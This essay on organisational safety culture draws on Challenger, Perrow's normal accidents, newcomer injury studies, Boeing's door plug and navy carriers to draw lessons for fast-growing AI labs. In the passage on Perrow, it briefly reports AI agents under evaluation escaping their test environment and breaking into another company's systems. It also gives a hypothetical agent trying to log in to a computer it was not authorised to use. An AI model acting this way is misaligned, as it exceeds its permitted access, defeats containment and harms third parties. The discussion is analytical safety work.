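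An organisation needs more than a safety team to have a good safety culture. The IAEA expects large nuclear organisations to have an independent unit that oversees safety and reports to senior managers, but this is one of many expectations. Others cover what managers reward, whether staff report their own errors, and whether enough experienced people are available to do the work without rushing. A lab could employ 300 safety researchers and still have a poor safety culture if its product engineers earn bonuses only for shipping on time and assume that the researchers will catch whatever they miss.

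Merely believing that the technology is dangerous does not help much either. In an online discussion, the spouse of a scientist who had worked in a virus laboratory recalled that everyone there had an advanced degree, wore a pressurised suit, and had to pass an exam after about a month of safety training. Yet people put off replacing their suits' filters and batteries when the indicator showed it was needed. They also delayed replacing the lamps that disinfected the lab, and stayed all night without proper sleep to finish experiments. The spouse thought they had relaxed because nothing bad had happened so far. Nobody in the story doubted that the viruses were dangerous, though it is a second-hand account of one unnamed laboratory.

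### Five habits of high-reliability organisations

Some organisations, such as aircraft carriers, run hazardous operations for years with very few serious accidents. The management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe attribute this to five habits.

They call the first one preoccupation with failure, or treating a near miss as evidence that something is wrong rather than that the safeguards work. Suppose an AI agent tries to log in to a computer it isn't authorised to use and fails only because the password has expired. A lab with this habit investigates as thoroughly as if the agent had got in. It might also hold a premortem before a launch, in which staff imagine the launch has gone badly and explain why. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) extends the idea to research, proposing that scientists invite public audits and outside attempts to break their results.

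The second habit is reluctance to simplify. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA staff had classed the damage to it as a "tile problem", a matter for routine maintenance, and so took it less seriously. An AI lab makes the same mistake if it labels every strange result a "bug in the test" and stops investigating. It could ask someone from another team to read the model's full output before it settles on that explanation.

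Sensitivity to operations means knowing what is happening now rather than what was planned. A lab would need a current record of which models can reach the internet and which computers each can use, and its managers would sometimes read what the agents did that day instead of a weekly summary.

These organisations cannot foresee every failure, so they also practise recovering from failures, a habit called commitment to resilience. A lab might withdraw its newest model for an hour when nothing is wrong, to check that the old one still works and that the people on call know how to switch over. This requires spare capacity, because the lab has to keep computers free for the old model.

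The last habit is deference to expertise, which means that the person who knows most about a problem decides what to do, whatever their rank. When an alarm goes off at three in the morning, that person may be the junior engineer who built the monitoring system. In a lab with this habit, an engineer who thinks the alarm is real can stop a multimillion-dollar training run without first waking a vice-president.

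These habits are sensible, but the evidence that they prevent accidents is weaker than their reputation suggests. Researchers mostly derived them from case studies of organisations they picked for their good records, and organisations with worse records may have had the same habits. The habits may also work less well at a frontier lab, which keeps changing the technology it is trying to control, than on an aircraft carrier, where the crew practises the same operation every day.

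### Measuring safety culture

Attitudes are hard to observe, so assessors look for their effects. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA sends experts to a nuclear site to watch people work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine past decisions. The IAEA asks, for example, whether staff follow procedures when a quicker method is available and stop to think when something unexpected happens. It also looks at the backlog of repairs and how long safety systems are out of service.

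Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI developers could have to pass similar assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a scale that auditors could use, running from "pathological" cultures, where people deny problems and blame each other, to "generative" ones, where they look for hidden faults. So far, outsiders have mainly rated what the companies write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies and gave eight of them 10% or less for risk culture. Anthropic got 50%, thanks to a commitment to regular compulsory training in information security, though the virus laboratory also had compulsory training.

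Most research relies on questionnaires that measure safety climate, which is employees' shared view of how their employer handles safety at the time of the survey. Employees rate how far they agree with a series of statements, and researchers look at the average score and how much scores vary between people.

Researchers disagree about how useful safety climate scores are. He et al. (2019), in *How is safety climate formed*, call safety climate a "robust predictor of safety outcomes". *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* describes 25 years of struggle to find evidence of any link with actual safety performance. Clarke's 2006 pooled analysis of earlier studies falls between these positions. It found a correlation of about −0.33 between scores and later injuries, so higher scores went with fewer injuries but accounted for only about a tenth of the variation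 in injuries.

Part of the correlation between survey scores and injuries arises because people who have seen colleagues get hurt give their employer lower scores. Clarke found a weaker correlation of −0.22 when the injuries came before the survey. But *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated the views of individual workers from those of whole groups and found that, for groups, injuries predicted scores better than scores predicted injuries. A frontier lab might therefore score well simply because it has not yet had a serious accident.

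Accident counts are also unreliable. Beus and colleagues cite a US audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. A company that encourages reporting can therefore look more dangerous than one that punishes it.

Even an accurate survey soon goes out of date. In *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, Bergman, Payne and colleagues matched 7,467 survey responses from 42 sites of a chemical company with more than 14,000 incident records. The scores predicted the more severe incidents for only three months. According to Safety+Health's *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says*, the predictions were best in the first month, and Bergman said the survey had "basically no predictive power" from four months on. The exact cut-off may be specific to this company, but fast growth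 gives a frontier lab an extra reason to repeat its surveys often. At Anthropic's growth rate in the ten months to September 2026, more than a fifth of the staff would be new three months after a survey, even if nobody left.

Longer service seems to make people agree more about safety, though the evidence is mixed. Beus, Bergman and Payne (2010), in *The influence of organizational tenure on safety climate strength*, compared 80 worksites of a chemical company and found that opinions about safety varied less where average tenure was longer (a correlation of −0.24). When they controlled for age, the riskiness of the work and the average safety climate score, the linear relationship was no longer statistically significant, but they found a curved one, in which extra tenure mattered most at sites where it was already long. Sites with longer tenure did not have significantly better average scores.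 Agreement also does not guarantee safety, because long-serving staff can all stop noticing the same danger.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On earlier flights the gas had eroded some of the seals, although the design did not allow for any erosion. Engineers recorded the damage openly, but because the shuttle kept returning safely, they came to regard some erosion as acceptable.

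On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned NASA that the booster seals might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died.

In a 1996 book, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 to what she called the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts Vaughan's conclusion that the managers were competent and sincerely believed the launch was safe, and had not knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. But the schedule had slipped repeatedly, and the burden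 of proof had gradually shifted. Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe.

A run of safe flights was poor evidence for that belief. Challenger's last mission was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of getting through the first 24 without one. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote that the erosion and leaks were "warnings that something is wrong", even though they had not caused a catastrophe before.

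Norm dilution could not have caused this kind of drift on its own, because experienced people drifted too. Suppose a lab's written standard allows two alarming answers in every 1,000 tests, but before each release the team accepts 20% more than last time. After ten releases it accepts about 12. Someone who was there throughout has seen only small steps, each easy to justify by the one before. A newcomer who reads the standard in their first week sees that the lab accepts six times the limit. Low turnover doesn't protect a culture from drift, and it may leave the lab with fewer newcomers, who are the people most likely to notice.

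Newcomers are an unreliable safeguard, though. If nobody shows them the original standard, they will learn that 12 is normal, and once the veterans have left, perhaps nobody will remember that it used to be two. Newcomers also lack the knowledge to make some objections. The engineers who tried to stop the launch knew how the seals behaved in the cold, but someone hired that month probably wouldn't have. A lab needs people who understand its systems deeply as well as people who haven't got used to them, and it has to ask the newcomers what looks odd before they stop noticing.

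### The argument that AI companies are drifting

Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of drift and argue that all four operate at the frontier labs. Competition puts pressure on the labs to release models quickly. Each release that goes well makes the next one seem safe. The division of labour keeps safety researchers' concerns from the people who decide on launches. And the labs write, apply and enforce most of their own safety policies, so oversight is not independent.

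They do not claim to have shown that standards at the labs have fallen. Their evidence includes departures of safety researchers and revisions to safety policies, and they accept that both could also mean the companies are learning. To tell the difference, they suggest comparing successive versions of each company's policies. Changes that follow new findings about risk would suggest learning, while rules that loosen when a rival gains ground would suggest drift. Until somebody does this, the argument rests mainly on an analogy with Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. The comparison leaves out companies that faced the same pressures and had no disaster, so it can't show how often drift ends badly.

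The labs talk about catastrophic risk constantly, which is one advantage they have over NASA. Barkett and colleagues doubt that this is enough if the pressures stay the same, though they concede that this is hard to verify. They recommend that safety staff report to managers not responsible for meeting launch dates, and that objections receive a written answer. They also want to require separate evidence of safety for each new model, however well the last one behaved.

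Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *Unsafe at any AUC*, although they have little patience with speculation about superintelligence and are more concerned with harms from AI already in use. They warn that a company can't simply add a safety culture, and they object to engineers who treat culture like "an operating system to be installed", a comparison borrowed from the sociologist Susan Silbey. For example, a company might appoint an official critic to argue against every launch, but experiments on teams have found that such critics have little effect when colleagues can tell that the dissent isn't genuine. Documentation can also become a ritual that people complete after making the decision.

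Kroll and colleagues' positive example is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large websites running. Each service gets an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure, and if it exceeds that amount, the company delays new features. Managers can override the limit but must explain why afterwards. Kroll and colleagues think this works because leaders commit to it before they know which launch it will delay. A frontier lab could similarly decide, before it tests a model, which results would postpone the release. Websites are an easier case, however, because an outage costs the company money at once, while a lab may not find out for months that it released something dangerous.

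### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will eventually have catastrophic accidents however good their safety culture is. He called these normal accidents, because they result from how the system is built. The parts of such a system affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and the system is tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to understand what is happening and step in.

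Three Mile Island was Perrow's leading example. A relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators, who had trained for other faults, acted on a mistaken idea of the reactor's state. Barkett and colleagues think culture also contributed, because the operators had got used to dealing with small anomalies informally instead of reporting them. Perrow's theory also implies that extra safeguards can backfire, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest. Kroll and colleagues note that duplicating a check may create new risks.

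Perrow's theory is difficult to test against the claims for high-reliability organisations, because his supporters can attribute a plant's 30 years without a disaster to luck, and his critics can attribute a later disaster to a decline in its culture. Experts do not even agree about Chernobyl. Kroll and colleagues cite it as an accident in which investigators found no departure from procedure. The IAEA withdrew some of its original accusations against the operators, but still concluded that they had broken operating rules and made unapproved changes to a test. Its account is more detailed and convincing on this point, though the IAEA also blames the physics of the reactor.

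Frontier labs run systems of both kinds. If a lab releases a chatbot to a thousand users and waits a month before offering it to more, the coupling is loose, because staff have time to notice a problem and withdraw the model. Thousands of AI agents that write and run code around the clock are much closer to the systems Perrow described. Barkett and colleagues mention that in July 2026, OpenAI agents being evaluated combined several security weaknesses to escape their test environment and break into another company's systems. Better habits might have closed some of those gaps. But if Perrow is right, a lab that runs enough agents this way will eventually miss a dangerous combination of weaknesses, even if it hires slowly and trains everyone well. Cutting the agents' connections to other systems, or making them wait for approval before they act, would then improve safety more than any change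 to the culture.

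## Newcomers and accidents

A company can hire so fast that its safety culture weakens and still have no more accidents than before, because supervisors catch the newcomers' mistakes or because mistakes in that kind of work rarely cause harm. Whether newcomers cause accidents is therefore a separate question. Factories and hospitals provide better evidence on it than AI companies do, since they have far more accidents to count.

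### Injury rates by time in the job

The Institute for Work & Health (2009) summarised a study by two of its researchers, Curtis Breslin and Peter Smith, of compensation claims in Ontario for injuries that made employees miss work. In 2000, people in their first month in a job had four times the claim rate of people who had been in theirs for more than a year. In the second month the rate was still double. Among men, the first-month rate was five times the rate for those with more than a year in the job, and among women it was 3.3 times.

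Young people change jobs more often and tend to get hurt more often, so Breslin and Smith adjusted for age, sex, sector and whether the work was manual. *Study finds persistence of higher injury risk for new workers* (Institute for Work & Health, 2012) describes a follow-up covering 1999 to 2008. Injuries became rarer overall during that decade, but people in their first month still had more than three times the risk of established workers. New workers over 45 had the highest risk of all, so youth can't be the main explanation.

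Newcomers may also get the most dangerous tasks. If a roofing firm always sends its latest recruit up the ladder, the recruit's injuries are weak evidence about the effect of inexperience, and a category as broad as "manual work" hides the difference in tasks. *Overrepresentation of New Workers in Jobs with Multiple Carcinogen Exposures in Canada* found that people with less than six months in a job were more likely than others to work with several cancer-causing substances.

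Kubo, Cullen and colleagues (2013), in *Piecewise exponential models to assess the influence of job-specific experience*, followed 81,301 hourly workers at 207 American aluminium plants over 12 years, so many people appeared in the data both as newcomers and as experienced workers. They adjusted for how physically demanding each job was, but had direct measurements from only 11 plants and estimated the rest. The monthly risk of injury was 25% to 32% higher during the first year in a job than afterwards.

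That looks much smaller than the fourfold difference in Ontario, but the two results are compatible. If the risk is four times normal in the first month, double in the second and normal after that, the average over the whole year is a third above normal. (The injuries differ too. Most of the aluminium workers needed only first aid, whereas the Ontario claimants had to miss work.)

The gap looks wider in figures that aren't adjusted for age. *Impacts of Employee Tenure on Workers’ Compensation Claim Frequency in California* (Zhang, Yu and Chen, 2024) found that people with less than a year's service made 2.2 times as many claims as the average worker, or about three times as many as workers with longer service. Newcomers to office work made about twice as many as the average office worker, so the pattern isn't limited to jobs with ladders and machinery. But people with short service are younger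 on average and probably do different tasks, so these figures are likely to exaggerate the effect of being new.

| Newcomers | Compared with | Ratio of injury rates | Allows for age and type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario workers, first month | More than a year in the job | 4 | Yes |
| Ontario workers, second month | More than a year in the job | about 2 | Yes |
| US aluminium workers, first year | Later years in the job | 1.25 to 1.32 | Yes |
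| California workers, first year | All workers | 2.2 | No |
| California office workers, first year | All office workers | about 2 | No |

Not every study finds that new workers are injured more often. The Institute for Work & Health's *Review confirms prevention system’s message about injury risks and new workers* (2019) reports on a systematic review that Breslin led. Of six reasonably good studies of sudden injuries during the first year on the job, four found a significantly higher risk and two didn't. Another six, on strains and similar problems, were inconclusive. Breslin said researchers still don't understand why new workers get hurt more. Newcomers may lack skill, not know the workplace, be afraid to ask questions, or face more hazards.

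Researchers have studied growth itself less. The institute's 2009 summary includes a study of Ontario firms by Emile Tompa and Miao Fang, who found that firms whose staff had grown by more than 25% in a year had about 8% more claims per worker than firms of stable size. Firms that had opened that year or the year before had 25% more.

The 8% is roughly what one would expect from Kubo and colleagues' results. Suppose a fifth of a firm's staff leave every year. If the firm grows by half in a year, newcomers go from 20% of its staff to 47%. If each newcomer is 30% more likely to get hurt, the injury rate for the whole firm rises by about 8%. If newcomers had three times the risk, as in the unadjusted California figures, it would rise by 38%. If the firm tripled in a year and newcomers had 30% higher risk, it would rise by about 15%.

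If newcomers also made their established colleagues careless, fast-growing firms should have more extra injuries than the newcomers alone can explain. Tompa and Fang's result suggests that any such excess is small, but it is an average across firms of all kinds, so it can't rule one out in a particular company.

Moving staff between jobs also creates newcomers. Kubo and colleagues treated anyone who moved to a substantially different job within the company as new again. After adjusting for time in the current job, they found that people in their first job at the company had at least 10% fewer injuries than colleagues who had moved between jobs. A lab that keeps all its staff but reassigns half of them every year may therefore have far more newcomers than new hires.

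Experience gained elsewhere seems to help newcomers avoid injury. *Job tenure and work injuries* found that it protected workers over 30 in Italy, which is some support for hiring people who have already done hazardous work. Training should also help, but in a Canadian survey more than three quarters of employees in their first year said they had received no safety training. Instruction alone may not be enough. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk* cites Canadian research in which apprentices often skipped safety rules to keep up with production unless experienced colleagues showed them how to work safely and still keep up.

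All these studies count injuries to the workers themselves. A machinist who reaches past a guard may get a fright in the first week and never do it again. But an engineer at a frontier lab who skips a test may not find out for months, if ever, that it mattered, so the risk from newcomers may not fall as quickly there as it does in a factory.

### The July effect in hospitals

Hospitals provide evidence about whether newcomers endanger other people. Newly qualified doctors start their training posts in July in the United States and on the first Wednesday in August in England. If newcomers make hospitals more dangerous, patients should do worse just after the changeover, a pattern known as the July effect. Because the start dates are fixed, this is a cleaner test than comparing growing companies with stable ones, which may differ in many other ways.

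Young and colleagues reviewed the research in 2011 and concluded that "mortality increases and efficiency decreases in hospitals because of year-end changeovers", as quoted in *Exploring the 'January effect' at a university hospital in Pakistan*. The studies varied too much for them to say how large the risk was. *Insights into temporal patterns of hospital patient safety* says that lower efficiency meant longer stays, longer procedures and higher charges. It calls the evidence for the July effect generally weaker than that for a similar effect at weekends.

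*A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes*, published the following year, gives a different impression. Of its 19 studies, 14, mostly of surgery, found no difference between the start of the training year and other months. One of the other five found more preventable complications but no more deaths. Another found a death rate that was higher in July and fell as the year went on. The remaining three reported a spike in fatal medication errors, slightly worse results from an operation to drain fluid from children's brains, and less satisfied patients.

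More recent studies have also found no July effect. *Influence of Admission Time on Health Care Quality and Utilization* found that stroke patients admitted in July were no more likely than others to die within 30 days or to need readmission within 14. *No evidence of a July effect in a low-middle income country* (Toumi, Meddeb and colleagues, 2023) compared the first and last months of the training year in a Tunisian intensive care unit.

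A single hospital has too few patients to show whether deaths rise when new trainee doctors start. If 2% of patients normally die and the changeover raises this to 2.1%, a study would need more than 300,000 patients in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. *Early In-Hospital Mortality following Trainee Doctors' First Day at Work* makes this criticism of most earlier American studies, which covered one hospital or a few in the same region.

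The larger studies tend to find an effect. One covered about a fifth of American hospitals for five years and compared teaching hospitals with others. Deaths and lengths of stay rose at the teaching hospitals around the changeover. In England, emergency patients admitted on the new doctors' first day had about 6% higher odds of dying within a week than those admitted on the last Wednesday in July, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The results of different studies most likely conflict because the average effect is real but small.

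Supervision may keep the effect small, though the evidence is indirect. A new surgeon usually operates with a senior one in the room, which could explain why many of the surgical studies found nothing. The study of children's brain operations, which did find a small effect, stressed the need for supervision. Longer stays and procedures also make sense if senior doctors are checking more of the work, because inexperience then mainly causes delays. But *Influence of Admission Time* cites one study with the opposite pattern, in which deaths rose in surgery but not in general medicine or intensive care. To measure the effect of supervision, researchers would have to compare closely supervised newcomers with loosely supervised ones, which comparisons of July with other months don't do.

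Teaching hospitals also have advantages that a fast-growing company lacks. They know months ahead how many newcomers will arrive and when, and most of the nurses and senior doctors stay. In a company that has tripled in a year, many supervisors may be new as well.

### Toyota's recalls

Toyota is probably the best-known company to have blamed safety problems on its own growth. In late 2009, it began recalling cars because a loose floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. WBUR's *Toyota CEO Apologizes For Recall, Accidents* (2010) put the total at 8.5 million cars by 24 February 2010, when the company's president, Akio Toyoda, testified to a US House committee.

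Toyoda told the committee he feared the pace of growth "may have been too quick", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota president apologizes at House hearing*. He said the company had pursued growth "over the speed at which we were able to develop our people". *Toyoda testimony* (Roland, 2010) reported that he also said in his written statement that Toyota's priorities, which were supposed to be safety first, then quality, then volume, "became confused".

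Toyota had grown slowly by the standards of technology firms. It sold about 6.1 million vehicles in the year to March 2003 and 8.9 million in the year to March 2008, an increase of about 8% a year, and its workforce grew more slowly than its sales. If growth at that rate caused Toyota's problems, companies that double in a year have more reason to worry, but the slow rate is also a reason to doubt that growth was the main problem.

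Part of the public alarm had little to do with how Toyota built its cars. The US road-safety regulator asked NASA engineers to help investigate whether faulty electronics were making the cars accelerate without warning, as many people suspected. In February 2011 the government announced that the engineers had found no electronic cause, though they cautioned that this did not prove one was impossible. The floor mats and sticking pedals were real defects, but the regulator concluded that in many other cases the driver had probably pressed the wrong pedal.

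The real defects are hard to connect to new employees. An outside supplier made the sticking pedals, and a mat that slides under a pedal is a problem of design, or of how the company dealt with complaints. Toyota may have had too few experienced engineers to supervise its suppliers and study those complaints properly, which would fit what Toyoda said. But he did not identify any new employee or team whose mistake had led to a defect. Growing too fast was also one of the less damaging things a car company's president could admit to at such a hearing.

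The evidence against Toyota's management is stronger. In 2014 the company agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal case and admitted that it had misled American consumers about both the mats and the pedals. Slower hiring wouldn't have prevented that deception. Toyoda blamed the defects on both underdeveloped staff and confused priorities, and his testimony doesn't show which did more harm. A company determined to sell more cars will both stretch its experienced people and hurry them.

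### Boeing's door plug

Investigators documented Boeing's case in far more detail. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max at about 14,800 feet, a few minutes after leaving Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills the opening for an emergency exit that an airline doesn't need. One flight attendant and seven passengers suffered minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), concludes that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

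The trouble began in September 2023 at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, with five faulty rivets next to the plug. A supplier's mechanic couldn't replace them until somebody opened the plug, which meant taking out the bolts. Boeing's rules required a removal record for this, listing the steps for putting everything back and the inspections to confirm it. On 17 September, someone noted in the factory's tracking system that if the job needed a removal, this record had to be written first.

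The next morning the plug was open, and there was no record of its removal. On the evening of 19 September somebody closed it without the bolts. A photograph that employees exchanged that evening showed three of the four bolt locations, all empty. Without a removal record, nobody knew to inspect the plug. An inspector signed off the related work the following day after checking only the paperwork, and by then wall panels covered the plug.

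Boeing had 24 people working on the 737's doors. The most experienced had worked on them for about 25 years and usually opened the plugs when necessary, but he was on leave on both days. He had shown one or possibly two colleagues how to open them. The NTSB interviewed four others on the team, including a team leader, and none had ever opened a plug. Each had less than two years' experience with the 737's doors, though one had been at Boeing for 15 years.

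Those four had all worked on the doors for about 18 months or more, so they weren't newcomers by the definition most injury studies use. But they were new to this task because it was so rare. Between the start of 2022 and September 2023, the factory recorded opening plugs on only six aircraft, or roughly one in a hundred, since it was producing at least 30 a month. Time in the job is a good measure of how familiar people are with routine work, but it can badly overstate their readiness for unusual work. An engineer at a frontier lab who has released 20 models but never withdrawn one could be similarly unprepared for a withdrawal.

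The door team's inexperience was part of a wider loss of experience at Boeing. The company cut production after two fatal 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019 and stopped replacing people who left. It then lost more staff because of the pandemic, especially those old enough to retire. In 2022 Boeing began hiring heavily to restore production, and many recruits had never worked in manufacturing. In an interview with investigators, the head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to between 25% and 30% over the previous decade.

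Boeing was rebuilding its workforce rather than growing beyond its previous size. It had produced about 52 aircraft a month before 2018, then fewer than ten, and was back to between 30 and 38 before the accident. The case is evidence about losing experienced people and replacing them quickly, which can leave an organisation with as many newcomers as rapid growth does.

Boeing's training was also weak. Recruits took a basic course and had to pass checks, but then learned their specific jobs from whoever was available. Boeing had no list of tasks for door workers to master, no system for grading them and no record of what they had learned, so it could not reliably tell who could open a door plug.

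Ignorance of the removal record is a less convincing explanation. All five door workers interviewed had written such records before, although the least experienced had done it only "once or twice". The instructions could also have confused a veteran, because they ran to more than 50 pages and gave more exceptions than reasons to write a record.

The problem began before the recruits of 2022 arrived. Boeing had substantially revised the instructions 11 times since 2013, and between 2018 and 2023 they featured in 16 cases in which Boeing or its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reported a breach of the rules. Missing records had been a problem for at least ten years. None of Boeing's fixes worked, but because it kept trying, this wasn't quite the normalisation of deviance that preceded the Challenger disaster. Boeing's files contained proper records for all 62 earlier occasions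 on which they showed that someone had opened or removed a plug, but a search of the files can't find jobs that nobody recorded.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's "failure to provide adequate training, guidance, and oversight" to ensure that workers could follow the removal process consistently and correctly. It named the FAA's ineffective supervision of Boeing as a contributing factor. The statement of cause does not mention inexperienced staff. The NTSB said that a relatively inexperienced workforce can still meet safety standards if it has thorough training, clear guidance and effective oversight. It criticised Boeing for never assessing the risks of relying on such a workforce.

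Boeing had some warning. By early 2023, experienced workers were reporting that newer ones needed more training. In June, Boeing began a formal review of the risks in its removal process, but it had not finished the review when the accident happened.

The role of production pressure is less clear. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that factory workers had felt pressed to work too fast and to do jobs they weren't qualified for. In the NTSB's account of its interviews, several production workers mentioned pressure, but most didn't consider it undue, and none said anyone had pressed them to work beyond their abilities. The NTSB had planned a wider survey of Boeing's safety culture for October 2024, but a seven-week strike stopped production first. The NTSB then dropped the survey because the answers would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023. It concluded that it couldn't assess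 whether there had been adverse pressure on the production line.

The handling of the plug is consistent with haste. The aircraft kept moving along the production line while it waited for the rivets, and somebody shut the plug in the evening, although a qualified door worker could have stayed late to do it or done it the next morning. A Boeing executive at first believed that the crew preparing to move the aircraft outside had pushed the plug shut, but later agreed that the interviews did not establish who had.

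None of the workers who gave statements or interviews said they knew who had opened the plug or closed it for the last time. Without the names, nobody can tell whether they were new workers who didn't know the rule or experienced workers in a hurry. Even so, if the factory had trained more people to open plugs, at least one of them would more likely have been available that day.

The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, instead emphasised that Boeing had relied on "a single point of failure", namely one person remembering to file one record, according to KUOW. Boeing and its supplier have since designed a plug with two extra devices to hold it in place if the bolts are missing. Workers can't install the wall panels until those devices are engaged, and any bolt they remove hangs in plain view from a cord. The design should protect passengers from mistakes by experienced workers as well as newcomers.

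## Staying safe with constant newcomers

The US Navy's experience partly supports the NTSB's view that an inexperienced workforce can meet safety standards. Very young crews work among running jet engines and live bombs on its aircraft carriers, and the navy replaces nearly all the crew members within a few years. Its nuclear submarine force is a closer match for a frontier lab because it grew quickly while its technology was new, but the force also lost a submarine with everyone on board.

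### Flight operations on aircraft carriers

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described two aircraft carriers they had followed through training and across the Pacific. One senior officer said the navy manned these ships with 20-year-olds, half of whom had never seen an aircraft close up. Almost the whole crew changed about every 40 months, and half the officers changed every year.

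If departures are evenly spread, about 30% of the crew have been aboard for less than a year. A company that grew by 40% a year and lost nobody would have the same share of newcomers. Among the officers, the share matches that of a company that doubles in a year without losing anyone.

These figures overstate the crew's inexperience, because many people who are new to a ship are not new to the navy. They already know its ranks, rules and vocabulary, and some have served on other carriers. Chief petty officers, who are senior enlisted sailors, often spend their careers in one speciality and move between similar ships. A new officer therefore usually has a subordinate who knows the work thoroughly.

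Navy schools on shore teach only the basics, so carrier crews learn most of the job on board. Nearly everyone is both teaching and learning. A lieutenant commander may be mastering one job while training juniors and preparing for the next post. Because people arrive and leave at different times, there is nearly always somebody to learn from. A new ship lacks this continuity. One member of the research team watched a carrier leave the builder's yard and was struck by how much the crew had to learn before they could begin serious flying.

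Rochlin and colleagues even thought turnover helped. Young officers question old habits while the chiefs defend them, and procedures have to work whoever is on duty. But good ideas get lost when the people who had them move on. Without a low-turnover aircraft carrier for comparison, it is hard to say whether the newcomers make the ship safer or the navy just copes with them well.

Overlapping checks catch many mistakes. Before each landing on an aircraft carrier, the crew must adjust the machinery behind the stopping cables to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. Separate teams in different compartments set four engines by hand. The settings are repeated in two other places, and up to a dozen people may be listening for anything unusual. By April 1987, aircraft had landed on the carrier Enterprise 250,000 times, which involved about a million settings, and no recorded error had led to the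 loss of an aircraft.

That record is less remarkable than it sounds. Rochlin and colleagues used estimates from experienced crew to put the rate of serious errors across the fleet at about one per million settings. At that rate, a ship has a 37% chance of getting through a million settings without a serious error. Nobody recorded the errors that were corrected in time, so the newcomers may have made many of them.

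The navy has a strict formal hierarchy, but events on a flight deck can move too fast for anyone to consult a superior. Deference to expertise there means that even the lowest-ranking sailor has a duty to stop flight operations if they see a danger. Officers may criticise the decision later, but they don't punish false alarms and often praise correct ones in public.

Before a deployment, the crew also train in a series of exercises called a workup. They spend weeks handling aircraft one at a time, then gradually add more until they can launch and land them in quick succession. On one carrier, the navy cut the workup by two weeks to save money, and the crew had to finish training during a demanding ocean exercise. They managed it, but Rochlin and colleagues judged that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This is only one ship, but it suggests that a young crew's safety depends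 on preparation time that a hurried manager might consider unnecessary. Naval officers are also reluctant to admit that they aren't ready.

### Doubts about the carrier studies

Like most high-reliability research, the carrier studies have the weakness of choosing organisations for their good records. They also covered only part of each ship's work. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that flight operations are one of a carrier's many complex tasks, along with navigation, supply and weapons handling. Soule, in *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe*, adds that the original research left out the ships' propulsion plants and nuclear maintenance, where his own experience lies.

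One part of a ship can be much safer than another. The Enterprise had an excellent landing record, but it had recently run aground off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues thought this might have been partly due to a difficult exercise that combined two exercises usually held separately.

The best-known critic is the political scientist Scott Sagan. His 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* examined the American nuclear weapons forces, which had the discipline, training and backup systems that high-reliability researchers admire. He found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed jets before an officer stopped them.

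The danger in that case came from a safeguard, as Perrow's theory of normal accidents would predict. Sagan also argued that strong loyalty and secrecy, which help a military organisation keep its standards, give people reasons to hide mistakes. An organisation can then have a clean record while learning very little from its near misses. An admirer of the military could reply that no American nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident and that somebody did stop the pilots, though neither side can easily show how much of that was luck.

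The carrier studies show that one demanding operation combined large numbers of newcomers with a low accident rate, but they don't show which practices were responsible or whether another organisation could copy them.

### Rickover's nuclear navy

Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, ran the navy's reactor programme from its beginnings in the late 1940s until 1982. In June 1957 the navy had two nuclear ships in commission, both submarines. By October 1962 it had 26 nuclear submarines in operation and another 30 under construction, according to *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990). The number in operation had grown about 60% a year, slower than the recent growth of OpenAI or Anthropic but still fast for something so dangerous.

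Between 1960 and 1965, the number of missile submarines rose from 7 to 30, but the total number of submarines rose only from 113 to 134, according to *U.S. Navy Active Ship Force Levels, 1960-1969*. The navy therefore had plenty of experienced submariners to offer Rickover, but he turned most of them down because he thought many had picked up habits on diesel boats that would make them careless with reactors. By the mid-1960s, according to Krahn's *Naval Reactors (NR)*, the programme was recruiting its officers from universities and the Naval Academy and training them itself.

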